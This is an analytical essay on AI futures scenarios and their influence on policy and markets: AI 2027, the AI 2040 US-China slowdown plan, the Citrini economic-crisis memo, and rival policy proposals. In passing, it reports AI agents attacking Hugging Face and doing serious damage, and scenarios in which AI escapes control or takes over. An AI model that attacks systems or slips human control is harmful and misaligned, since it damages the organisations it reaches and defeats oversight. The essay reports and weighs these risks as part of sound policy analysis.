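Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge both limits, as well as their own known position in the debate. If the result holds up, it matters because the work that AI can't accelerate limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI does nine tenths of a research project 100 times faster and humans do the rest at their usual speed, the project takes 10.9 percent of the original time, so it goes only about nine times faster. To reach the 50-fold speed-up that AI 2027 assumes for September 2027, the part that AI can't accelerate must be less than 2 percent of the work.

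METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed points the other way. A doubling is compatible with large remaining bottlenecks, but it suggests that AI can speed up research considerably without doing all of it. In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. That judgement is less secure now. They conceded at the time that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened, and Narayanan said so again in July 2026 in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

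The normal-technology view has done better on adoption and the economy. In May, Thompson (2026) noted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent, three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), described people as taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

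These figures can't settle the dispute, however, because the AI 2027 team also expects an ordinary economy until shortly before strong AGI arrives. Evidence from inside the AI companies would better distinguish the two accounts, but most of it is secret, so officials on either side have a practical reason to support the transparency rules in the joint statement.

### Which mistake costs more

A government could restrict AI heavily and later find that it was a normal technology, or it could leave AI alone and lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people underestimate the first mistake. Nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they worked as well as they did because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the capabilities of the best models become widely available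 within months. A government serious about restriction would therefore have to keep extending it to open models, each new release, and perhaps researchers' travel.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to past government overreach. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. They also argue on principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

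The AI 2027 team answers with the example of COVID-19. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth in cases and expected a pandemic. Others trusted the general rule that most alarming predictions fail, and waited for proof. The team admits that it picked an example where the alarm was justified, and that it could have picked the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. It argues that people who are very uncertain about a danger shouldn't act as if they were certain of being safe.

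The team would weigh the two mistakes by their probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that restrictions would do 50 times as much good in a world where AI could escape control as they would do harm in a world where it couldn't. Restrictions would then be worthwhile if the chance of the dangerous world were above 1 in 51, about 2 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this method because nobody has a sound basis for the probability, and estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The team replies that the same is true of nuclear war, for which two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of death.

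Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection, which concerns the 50 and not the 2 percent. They believe restrictions could make a catastrophe more likely by concentrating AI in a few companies and denying defenders the tools they need. If they are right, restrictions do harm in both worlds, and no probability of disaster can justify them. But the effect depends on the restriction. A licensing system that protects two dominant companies might well make a catastrophe more likely in this way, whereas a limit on computing power for research that applied to every large company probably wouldn't.

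Either mistake could be hard to reverse. Governments seldom give up powers quickly, and nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that open releases could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend such releases and want policymakers to be ready to change course, which works only if the warning comes early enough.

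Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy but not of the dangers, and thinks AI may justify extraordinary government action. Accepting the first account doesn't require accepting the second. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker, unlike a hospital, doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI before doing harm. Slow adoption therefore gives no protection against attacks, and the case for resilience depends on defenders getting more out of AI than attackers do. They argue that this has usually happened in computer security, where defenders can search their own systems for flaws first, but they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk in the meantime.

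The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is relevant to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system without common sense would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did serious damage even though no one had put them in charge of anything important. But better security at the companies the agents broke into is the kind of defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that their policies may be right for a reason that contradicts their premise: if AI is unusually dangerous, slowing down the people who build defences is an even worse idea.

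## AI 2040 and the line between exploring and advocating

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, this time to show what it thinks governments should do. The group described it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, companies working at full speed would build superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree to slow down, and it arrives in 2040. Larsen led the work, with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Dean and two new co-writers. *AI 2040* is openly a work of advocacy, although it keeps the dated narrative of *AI 2027* and adds more than a dozen supplements on how the plan would work.

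### The deal with China

AI dominates the 2028 presidential election in the story, and the winner has to choose among five plans. Kokotajlo described them in an interview with Lawfare:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| C | Slows down by a few months while keeping its lead over China |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
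| A | Agrees with China to slow down, with each side able to check on the other |
| S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

Plan A has four principles, which Kokotajlo listed for Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The first is to buy time by not letting AI automate AI research at full speed. The second is total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models, but not the finished models or customers' conversations. The third is to spread AI widely, so that many companies in many countries catch up with the leaders and no single chief executive or president controls the best systems. The fourth is to make the build-up of computing power reversible, so that if the deal collapses, the world goes back to roughly what it had at the start.

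Neither government would trust the other to keep such a deal, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. Alexander explains how in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two countries could jointly control where new ones go. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead inspectors to many of the others. The team expects the search to find 98.5 percent of them. Some data centres would then only serve customers, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training new models. All training would happen in other data centres, where inspectors from both countries would log and publish the work.

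This is one of the better-supported parts of the plan. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, found that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though they would first have to build and install special hardware.

The missing 1.5 percent of chips is one reason why the plan doesn't delay superintelligence until 2100. The team calculated that a secret project with those chips would need more than a decade to become a serious threat. Agreements also break down over time, and Alexander gives the example of New START, the nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. Under the plan, companies instead improve AI until the mid-2030s, pause at the level of the best human experts, and use huge numbers of these systems for alignment work. Society still changes quickly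 during the slowdown. By 2036 or 2037 in the story, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year.

Publishing research would also help anyone who cheats. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, estimates that secret projects could use 38 percent of all AI progress under total transparency, but only 7 percent if researchers and auditors worked in isolation. Total transparency would give the wider world about 90 percent of the information it needs to judge safety, while isolation would give it almost none. The team accepts that secret projects would benefit because it would rather have many outside experts judging safety than one closed regulator.

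### Data centres in Mongolia

The plan lets countries keep adding chips during the slowdown, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous because takeoff would then be faster and governments could do very little in the time available. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, calculates how much faster. Computing power in the story grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the team estimates that each tenfold increase makes takeoff about five times faster. A takeoff that would have lasted a year in 2030 would then last about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of a threefold speed-up for each tenfold increase, which works out at about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040.

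AI 2040's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, China builds its own in Canada, and each country holds a switch that can disable the other's. If the deal broke down, China could easily overrun the American sites, so the Americans would wreck them first, and China would do the same to its sites in Canada. Both countries would be left with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Kokotajlo thinks this would be less likely to start a world war than missile attacks on data centres inside either country.

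Davidson's best objection is that a country might not use the switch. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side fires, but here a country that catches the other cheating has to use the switch, and it will lose its own data centres when the other retaliates. The plan exposes chip factories and robots in the same way, so the country would be sacrificing most of its physical economy to stop a takeoff that its leaders might think they could win. They would do it only if they were still convinced, perhaps ten years and several leaders later, that a fast takeoff was worse.

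Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but leans towards starting with the opposite approach, which is to stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but destroying existing chips would be very hard. However, better software is easier to steal and may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read.

### What the story can show

Writing the plan as a story exposed at least one gap in it. The AI Futures Project wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before AI could do all programming, but then noticed that much of the technology for verifying a pause didn't exist. It went back to an earlier point in the story and added a crash programme to develop that technology, and it also changed its real policy priorities.

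A story is much weaker evidence that people would agree with each other. In one scene, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI that keeps learning on the job. Because research is public, experts worldwide notice. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, American regulators want to ban it, and the president calls Xi Jinping. They threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The scene explains well how transparency could alert a president to a danger in time, but Xi gives way because the writers decided that he would.

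*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this scene, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. Two countries about to give each other the power to damage their economies would want to know what happens between a complaint and the destruction of the data centres. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, that even a loose arrangement would be better than an open race, and that the team would gladly adopt a better arrangement. This is a reasonable defence of a first draft, but the plan still lacks a dispute procedure, which negotiators would probably argue about longest.

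The essay also objects to the surveillance. Under the plan, customers would get a firm promise that nobody stores their queries on computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 high-end chips. The cap for computing without that promise is 100 billion, a million times higher. The writer who replied said the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and argued that the alternatives, apart from a full shutdown, would be worse for privacy because fewer companies and countries would control AI.

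Alexander says the writers set themselves a rule that America makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when that helps it. The rule lets them ask whether a wise American policy would survive selfish rivals, but not whether a president would adopt the policy or the next one would keep it. The team's own estimates on both points are low. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo raised his probability for something like Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, and the team gives a slowdown deal about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Together these imply about a 9 percent chance that the countries make the deal and keep it largely intact for a decade, which is probably lower than someone who had read only the story would guess.

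### A plan that Washington may refuse

Axios' *First look* noted that Congress was gridlocked, that the Trump administration had only just come round to AI safety, and that relations with China were tense. Kokotajlo expected resistance but answered that it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. Alexander offers two further reasons. Voters could use the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals, and a crisis tends to favour whoever has a plan ready. The COVID-19 pandemic supports the second reason, since governments that would have rejected lockdowns and mass cash payments in January 2020 adopted both within months.

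No official is known to have responded publicly to AI 2040. Semafor thought it read a bit like a fairy tale, in which leaders put aside politics and greed, but suggested that its promise of prosperity might win more support for AI safety than fear had. Kokotajlo replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something compelling.

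The writers did think about persuasion, however. According to Alexander, they moved a passage on auctioning galaxies out of the main text because they worried it would put off Washington policymakers. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum still found much of the piece too "out there" for ordinary politicians. Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that the team wrote so much about a race with China because that is how people in Washington already think.

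Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped the team improve the scenario before publication, argues that the scenario reinforces the idea of a race by treating rivalry as the starting point. Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right. But in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Washington would have dismissed a scenario that ignored the distrust between the two countries.

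A deal also has to satisfy both governments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would sign because it would get access to American research and time to catch up, and that Washington would refuse for the same reasons. A deal that kept America well ahead would look to Beijing like containment. The writers' best reply is that an uncontrolled takeoff threatens both countries, so both would gain from avoiding it, but this would persuade only leaders who already believe in the danger.

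Hardly anything important happens in the story before the deal, but within three weeks of publication Kokotajlo had come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argued that this would also slow China, because much Chinese progress builds on American research.

Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in September followed this new order. AI 2040 comes with a list of smaller near-term measures, including a rule that companies use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research. He proposed a stricter version to the senators, which would limit research to about 10 percent and doesn't need China's agreement. The testimony therefore draws more on AI 2040 than on AI 2027, and it suggests that the smaller measures may reach officials more easily than the deal itself.

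### The rival plans of July 2026

AI 2040 soon had competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* listed five other proposals from the same month:

| Date | From | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A body funded by industry and overseen by the government tests models before release |
| 24 July | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Support open-weight models, which give defenders more tools |
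| 27 July | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Mandatory safety tests, and tighter controls on the chips and methods that help China |
| 28 July | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Make "personal superintelligence" widely available |
| 28 July | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | Build international tools for slowing AI development |

Huang and Zuckerberg feared that a few gatekeepers would control AI, while Amodei and the employees feared that dangerous abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Plan A addresses both fears by making research public and banning new advanced open-weight models. This could win support from both camps, but Huang would oppose losing the open models, and Anthropic would oppose having to publish its methods.

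The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, comes closest to Plan A. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted the option to slow down, not a pause. A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, so the companies need someone else to hold them all to the same rules.

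Kokotajlo found the letter very encouraging and took it as a rejection of Plan D. The letter appeared 19 days after AI 2040, but there is no evidence that the scenario prompted it. Nolan connects it to the attack on Hugging Face and to Anthropic's warning in June that its models were already writing most of the company's code. The letter probably attracted so many signatures because it didn't specify who would slow down, when or by how much. AI 2040 specifies all three, and 1,200 employees of rival companies would be unlikely to sign a document that puts America's data centres in Mongolia.

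Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* avoids depending on one future in a different way, by recommending policies that would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates AI research. One of them is better technology for verifying agreements, so an official could fund the part of Plan A that has to come first without believing the rest of the scenario.

### Several futures instead of one

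Governments that commission scenarios usually want several. Britain's GO-Science published five in 2023 and another five in June 2026. Assigning probabilities to the latest five would make little sense, because GO-Science expects the real future to mix all of them. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues at RAND, likewise presents a set of "visions for potential AGI futures". An official can use such a set to look for policies that work in most of the futures, which a single recommended path doesn't allow.

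Think tanks also write sets of scenarios for officials without being commissioned by a government. The Center for Future Generations (CFG) published five scenarios in *Advanced AI possible futures* and later received a grant to explain such scenarios to European policymakers. The five differ in how fast AI improves and how many organisations control it. CFG consulted a group of independent experts and sought informal feedback from other scenario projects, including AI 2027.

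The summary of a set of scenarios can still steer readers. In one of CFG's five futures, investors stop paying for ever-larger AI projects and change arrives "incrementally rather than as a sudden revolution". But CFG's *The closing window for AI governance*, which draws policy lessons from the set, says that "across our scenarios we see rapid transformation ahead". CFG recommends that governments hire more technical experts, make policy faster and improve their foresight, partly through scenario exercises like its own. This may be good advice, and CFG gives it openly. But the slow future supports the call for urgency much less than the other four do, and an official who reads only the summary won't learn this.

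### Signs of advocacy

Since an exploratory label doesn't rule out advocacy, readers need signs they can check in the text itself. Three useful ones are which choices end well, who gets the blame, and which options the characters have:

| Sign | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Endings | Racing leads to an AI takeover; slowing down leads to a better outcome | The recommended plan succeeds |
| Blame | A company in a hurry and the officials who side with it | Seldom the United States, which makes only good choices |
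| Options | Keep using a suspect AI, or stop | Five plans, none of which has America slow down first and hope that China follows |

AI 2027 said it recommended nothing, yet all three signs favour slowing down. It has no third ending in which the suspect AI was harmless and a pause needlessly gave China the lead. A reader could easily take away a policy lesson despite the disclaimer.

This doesn't prove that they were hiding one, because someone who honestly expected a race to end in disaster would have written the same two endings. In the opening of AI 2040, the AI Futures Project sums up its earlier forecast, AI 2027, as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", so even its better ending leaves too much power in too few hands. A writer who only wanted to sell a slowdown would have had good reason to make that ending happier. The signs are most useful for showing a reader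 which missing ending to ask about.

AI 2040 states its purpose, but that statement doesn't reveal all the choices about what the story includes and omits. One of the writers admitted in the AI Futures Project's discussion with readers that the short stories about rival plans have less detail and end ambiguously. The supplements consider ways Plan A could fail, such as aggressive cheating by China, but the main story ends happily. A reader commented under the announcement that no candidate in the story proposes a government takeover of the AI companies, though this would be simple and might be popular. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the president's options don't include slowing down alone in the hope that China does the same, an approach close to the one he came to prefer within weeks.

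Ngo's main complaint is that AI 2040 is an "optimistic forecast", so readers can't tell what its writers want from what they expect. In the story's 2040, for example, humans hand a great deal of power to AI, but Mowshowitz says the writers would prefer a slower handover. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. This helps a careful reader, but not an official who has time only for the story. Ngo also suggested removing the later dates. Mowshowitz disagreed with both of Ngo's points, arguing that any story has to choose one path and that critics would have mocked a plan without dates.

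The team's broader reply is to ask for more scenarios. *Additional research for Plan A* invites people to change its assumptions, or to write about plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. Kokotajlo also wants governments to hold war games in which someone tries to break the plan. His example is the Japanese navy's rehearsal of its 1942 attack on Midway. The officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force, but the commanders dismissed the result because they thought the real Americans didn't know they were coming. An official could test Plan A the same way by giving someone playing China's leader Davidson's problem, in which the Americans have cheated but punishing them would destroy most of China's economy too.

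## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: an economic scenario that reportedly moved share prices

Investors can act on a scenario within minutes, and their trades affect public prices, whereas officials may take months to act and leave no record of why they did. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, which publishes stock-market research for newsletter subscribers, released *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. The scenario, about 7,000 words long, describes how office workers losing their jobs to AI could cause an economic crisis in the United States. Alap Shah, who runs the investment fund Lotus Technology Management, suggested the idea, and Citrini wrote the text. The next day, shares in several companies that appear in the scenario fell sharply.

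### From cheaper software to unpaid mortgages

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the memo that makes up Citrini Research's scenario, is written as if by an analyst looking back from 30 June 2028. By then, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38 percent below its peak.

In the scenario, the trouble begins with the coding tools of late 2025. By mid-2026, companies can build rough copies of the software they rent, so they demand discounts. ServiceNow, a real software company, charges for each employee who uses its products, so when its customers lay off 15 percent of their staff, they also cancel 15 percent of their licences. ServiceNow then lays off some of its own staff and spends the savings on AI.

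In the scenario, AI agents are shopping for people without waiting for instructions by early 2027. An agent doesn't use an app out of habit, so before each order it compares the delivery company DoorDash with the restaurant's own website and twenty new competitors. It also avoids the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. Companies that relied on customers' habits and impatience lose much of their income.

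In Citrini's scenario, companies spend savings from layoffs on more AI, which leads to more layoffs. Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by $15 million, so a recession gives it no reason to stop buying AI. The people it laid off spend less, so other companies sell less and buy AI to protect their profits. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

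The loop depends on a fairly small number of layoffs causing a large fall in spending. Citrini estimates that white-collar workers hold half of American jobs and drive about 75 percent of discretionary spending (spending on things people can do without). It assumes that losing 2 percent of white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. But if 2 percent of these workers, with average spending habits, stopped all such spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent. The rest has to come from layoffs among the best paid, or from cutbacks by people who still have jobs but are afraid of losing them. Both happen in the story, though Citrini doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

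In the second half of 2027, the losses reach lenders. Private credit funds, which lend to companies but are not banks, have financed buyouts of software companies on the assumption that customers will keep renewing. The software companies default, and some of the losses fall on life insurers that had put their customers' savings into the loans. By 2028, investors are worrying about the $13 trillion mortgage market. Citrini describes a product manager whose earnings fall from $180,000 a year to $45,000 when she becomes an Uber driver. Someone like her could be unable to repay her mortgage even if she had excellent credit when she took it out.

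Lenders are in fact exposed to software companies. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026) estimated that at the end of 2025, private credit funds held over $500 billion in loans to companies that rent out software, or 19 percent of the funds' direct lending.

Citrini calls the gap between a booming AI industry and a shrinking consumer economy "Ghost GDP". It is the part of GDP (the total value of what a country produces) that counts in official statistics but "never circulates through the real economy". In the memo, a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but buys no lunches, cars or houses.

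Low unemployment in 2026 does not refute the memo's scenario, in which the headline rate still looks unremarkable at the end of that year and the recession is evident only by the second quarter of 2027.

### What fell on 23 February

On Monday the Dow Jones index lost 821 points, its worst day in over a month, according to Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that all three main American indexes fell by more than 1 percent. Some companies did much worse:

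| Company | Fall on 23 February | Role in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13% | None |
| Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler | More than 9% each | None |
| American Express | 7.3% | Loses card fees and well-paid customers |
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Loses customers to shopping agents |
| KKR and Blackstone | At least 6% each | Suffer when software loans default |

The biggest falls in the table were at companies that Citrini hadn't mentioned. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) notes that IBM had its worst day since 2000. heise online's *Nervous stock markets* suggests that a statement from Anthropic may have caused IBM's fall. According to Digital Today, Anthropic had announced that day that its Claude Code tool could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers.

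Investors also had a trade dispute to worry about. According to Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026), President Trump had raised global tariffs to 15 percent after the Supreme Court rejected his earlier ones, and the European Parliament had paused its approval of a trade deal. KKR and Blackstone had been under pressure since the previous week, when news broke that another private credit firm, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals, according to *Stock Market Update*.

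The best evidence that the scenario moved prices is that DoorDash's shares fell about five percentage points more than the main indexes. Citrini had called DoorDash the "poster child" for companies that agents would ruin, and neither tariffs nor COBOL has much to do with food delivery. American Express shares also fell, by about twice as much as the financial sector.

Many investors were already selling. BIS found that software shares had lost almost 30 percent between October 2025 and February 2026. Choe (2026) reported in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* that the S&P 500 fell 1.6 percent on 12 February as investors dumped shares in companies that AI might hurt. Reuters reported in *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) that several gloomy essays about AI had also circulated among investors that month.

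The timing of Monday's trading doesn't separate the scenario's effect from other causes either. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, was surprised that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose, although Citrini had published the day before. Traders may have spent the morning sharing the memo, or they may have been reacting to Monday's other news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), a study of how shares responded to several AI announcements, excluded 23 February from its main results because the date overlapped with another event a day later. Around that later event, unusual trading rose almost as much in the study's control companies as in the service vendors it examined.

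Prof G Media's *Did Markets Overreact to Citrini’s AI Scenario?* states that the scenario erased $300 billion in market value, but those losses had several causes. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggests that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". A better estimate of the scenario's effect would compare the companies it named with close competitors it left out.

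The Nasdaq rose 1.1 percent on Tuesday, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic's talk of partnerships with existing businesses helped shares recover. The Dow was about 6 percent higher on 22 June than at the February close, according to figures from Trading Economics' *The Dow Jones Index Closes 1.78% Lower* (2026).

A story can therefore reach traders over a weekend and probably help to move particular shares on the next trading day. The price moves are much weaker evidence that anyone believed the story. A trader who thinks the memo is nonsense might still sell DoorDash shares because they expect other people to sell. The later recovery doesn't show that investors rejected the story, since an index also includes companies that could gain from AI. Later that week, the payments company Block announced that it would cut 40 percent of its workforce, and its chief executive credited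 AI. Its shares jumped 25 percent, just as layoffs raise share prices in the first stage of Citrini's story.

### Who stood to gain

Shah told Bloomberg TV on Tuesday that his fund held short positions in companies it expected AI to disrupt. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Shah also said the fund owned many semiconductor shares, according to Taipei Times (2026). Chipmakers prosper in the scenario, and shares in three of Asia's largest each rose more than 2.5 percent that day. Shah said the size of the market reaction had surprised him.

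The memo names Shah and his firm but doesn't disclose these positions. He may still be sincere, because investors normally bet on what they expect. Aschenbrenner had likewise launched a fund based on the ideas in his own essay. But a writer who profits when readers are frightened has a reason to choose the more frightening version of a story, and readers need to know about the bet to take that incentive into account. Shah didn't identify his shorts in the interview, so it is unclear what, if anything, the fund gained from Monday's falls.

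Citrini, which had more than 119,000 subscribers, also benefited from the attention. On the day share prices fell, Shah gave an interview that Coogan and Hays (2026) released as *Why My Article Just Tanked the Market*. Some critics had interests of their own. Banks and fund managers earn fees from people who stay invested, and Prof G Media told its readers that the fallen software shares were a great buy.

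Shah's policy advice matches his financial interests less closely. He wanted governments to tax windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses, and such a tax could hurt the chipmakers he had invested in.

### Where the lost wages go

Economists objected most strongly to the idea behind Ghost GDP. In national accounts, the value of a country's output equals the income people and companies earn from producing it. Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research, quoted by Finviz, argued that this income must go to someone, who will probably spend it.

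In Citrini's own example, a company cuts its payroll by $30 million, and all of the money stays in circulation. Half goes to AI suppliers, which spend much of it on chips, electricity and buildings. The other half goes to the company's shareholders, or to its customers if it lowers its prices.

But total spending can still fall if the people who receive the money save more of it. Suppose office workers spend 90 cents of each dollar they earn and shareholders spend 50. Moving $30 million from workers to shareholders would cut consumer spending by $12 million. The extra savings could pay for new factories or data centres, but companies build those only if they expect customers.

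BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* includes a more rigorous version of this worry. Its model has two types of household that spend different shares of any extra income. In one of its scenarios, the "demand bottleneck", productivity stalls because there is too little demand to justify expanding capacity. Weak demand slows the AI boom, a natural brake that Citrini's story lacks, so the result is a disappointing economy rather than a spiral.

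Mowshowitz called the scenario excellent speculative fiction, according to the CHRO Association, but argued that prices would fall as fast as wages and real wealth would rise. That would do little to help a borrower like Citrini's product manager. Her pay falls by three quarters, and even if prices fell as far, her mortgage payments would stay the same. Mowshowitz's larger objection was that AI this capable implies superintelligence, which would make the economic analysis irrelevant.

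The least convincing part of the story is how little the government does. In the scenario, Washington is still arguing about two bills when unemployment is at 10.2 percent. Salman Ahmed of the fund manager Fidelity International replied that "politicians are not stupid people" and would act to protect workers. The US government borrowed enormous sums during the COVID-19 pandemic, when unemployment rose suddenly. Citrini answers that everyone understood the pandemic to be temporary, and that governments might hesitate to pay for a change with no end in sight. That could well reduce or delay the help, but more than a year of recession is a long time for politicians facing an election to do nothing.

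Other critics doubted that the crisis would come so quickly. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that job postings for software engineers had recently jumped, and compared AI to Microsoft Office, which made office workers more useful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, treated Flight's reply as decisive. The reply is good evidence about early 2026, but Citrini asked what would happen if AI kept improving until it could also do the new jobs it creates.

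Citrini had told readers at the start that this was "a scenario, not a prediction", and at the end that some of it certainly wouldn't happen. Those caveats are a fair answer to critics who called the story improbable, because an exploratory scenario doesn't need to be likely. But a scenario about how an economy could fail does need a mechanism that could work, so the caveats don't answer the accounting objection. Shah's companion series also moved towards advocacy. Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming* notes that its third part proposed an "American Prosperity Compact" to deal with job losses.

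### The response in Washington

Two American officials publicly dismissed the scenario two days after it came out. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, called it "an interesting piece of science fiction" that broke some basic accounting rules of economics. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said it overstated the effect on jobs (Curran, 2026, *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*).

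AI 2027 took about seven weeks to get a passing remark from Vance. The market move probably explains much of the difference, because reporters ask economic officials about almost anything that might have moved the Dow by 800 points. Those officials also have a reason to sound calm on such a day, so their answers are weak evidence of how seriously they took the story.

Another Fed governor, Lisa Cook, gave a speech the same day that sounded closer to Citrini's scenario. In *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (Cook, 2026), she warned that the Fed's normal tools might not be able to reduce unemployment caused by AI without raising inflation. But she was describing an economy that keeps growing strongly while some workers lose their jobs. In Citrini's scenario, spending collapses, so inflation would be much less of an obstacle to cutting interest rates. Governor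 Michael Barr had also discussed AI and jobs five days before Citrini published, in *What will artificial intelligence mean for the labor market and the economy?* (Barr, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he thought AI could leave many workers essentially unemployable.

No legislator is known to have cited the scenario, and Congress was already worried about AI and jobs. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Senator Mark Warner's office (2025) quoted Hawley as saying that experts expected AI to push unemployment as high as 10 to 20 percent within five years, a range that included Citrini's figure. Representative Greg Casar opened his call for a tax on AI, The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), with warnings from Anthropic's chief executive and Bill Gates.

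The real proposal that most closely matches the scenario is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. It would give the public a stake in the biggest AI companies. A bill in Citrini's story, the "Shared AI Prosperity Act", would give the public a claim on the returns from AI. Although Sanders's bill came after the story, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) write in *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* that it took up their own framework.

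## Films and novels that moved presidents and legislators

People who argue that stories influence leaders usually cite a handful of films and one novel. In every case, experts or officials were working on the problem before the leader saw the film or read the novel. The 1983 film *WarGames* came closest to starting a policy, because it led Ronald Reagan to ask how secure military computers were. The novel *The Cobra Event* probably sped up American work on biodefence. There is little evidence that the other films changed a decision.

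| Story | Audience | What followed | Likely role of the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Day After* | Reagan, October 1983 | A softer line towards Moscow from 1984 | Strengthened a fear he already had |
| *WarGames* | Reagan, June 1983 | A directive on computer security, 1984 | Started the review behind it |
| *The Cobra Event* | Bill Clinton, early 1998 | A national stockpile of medicines | Sped up existing work |
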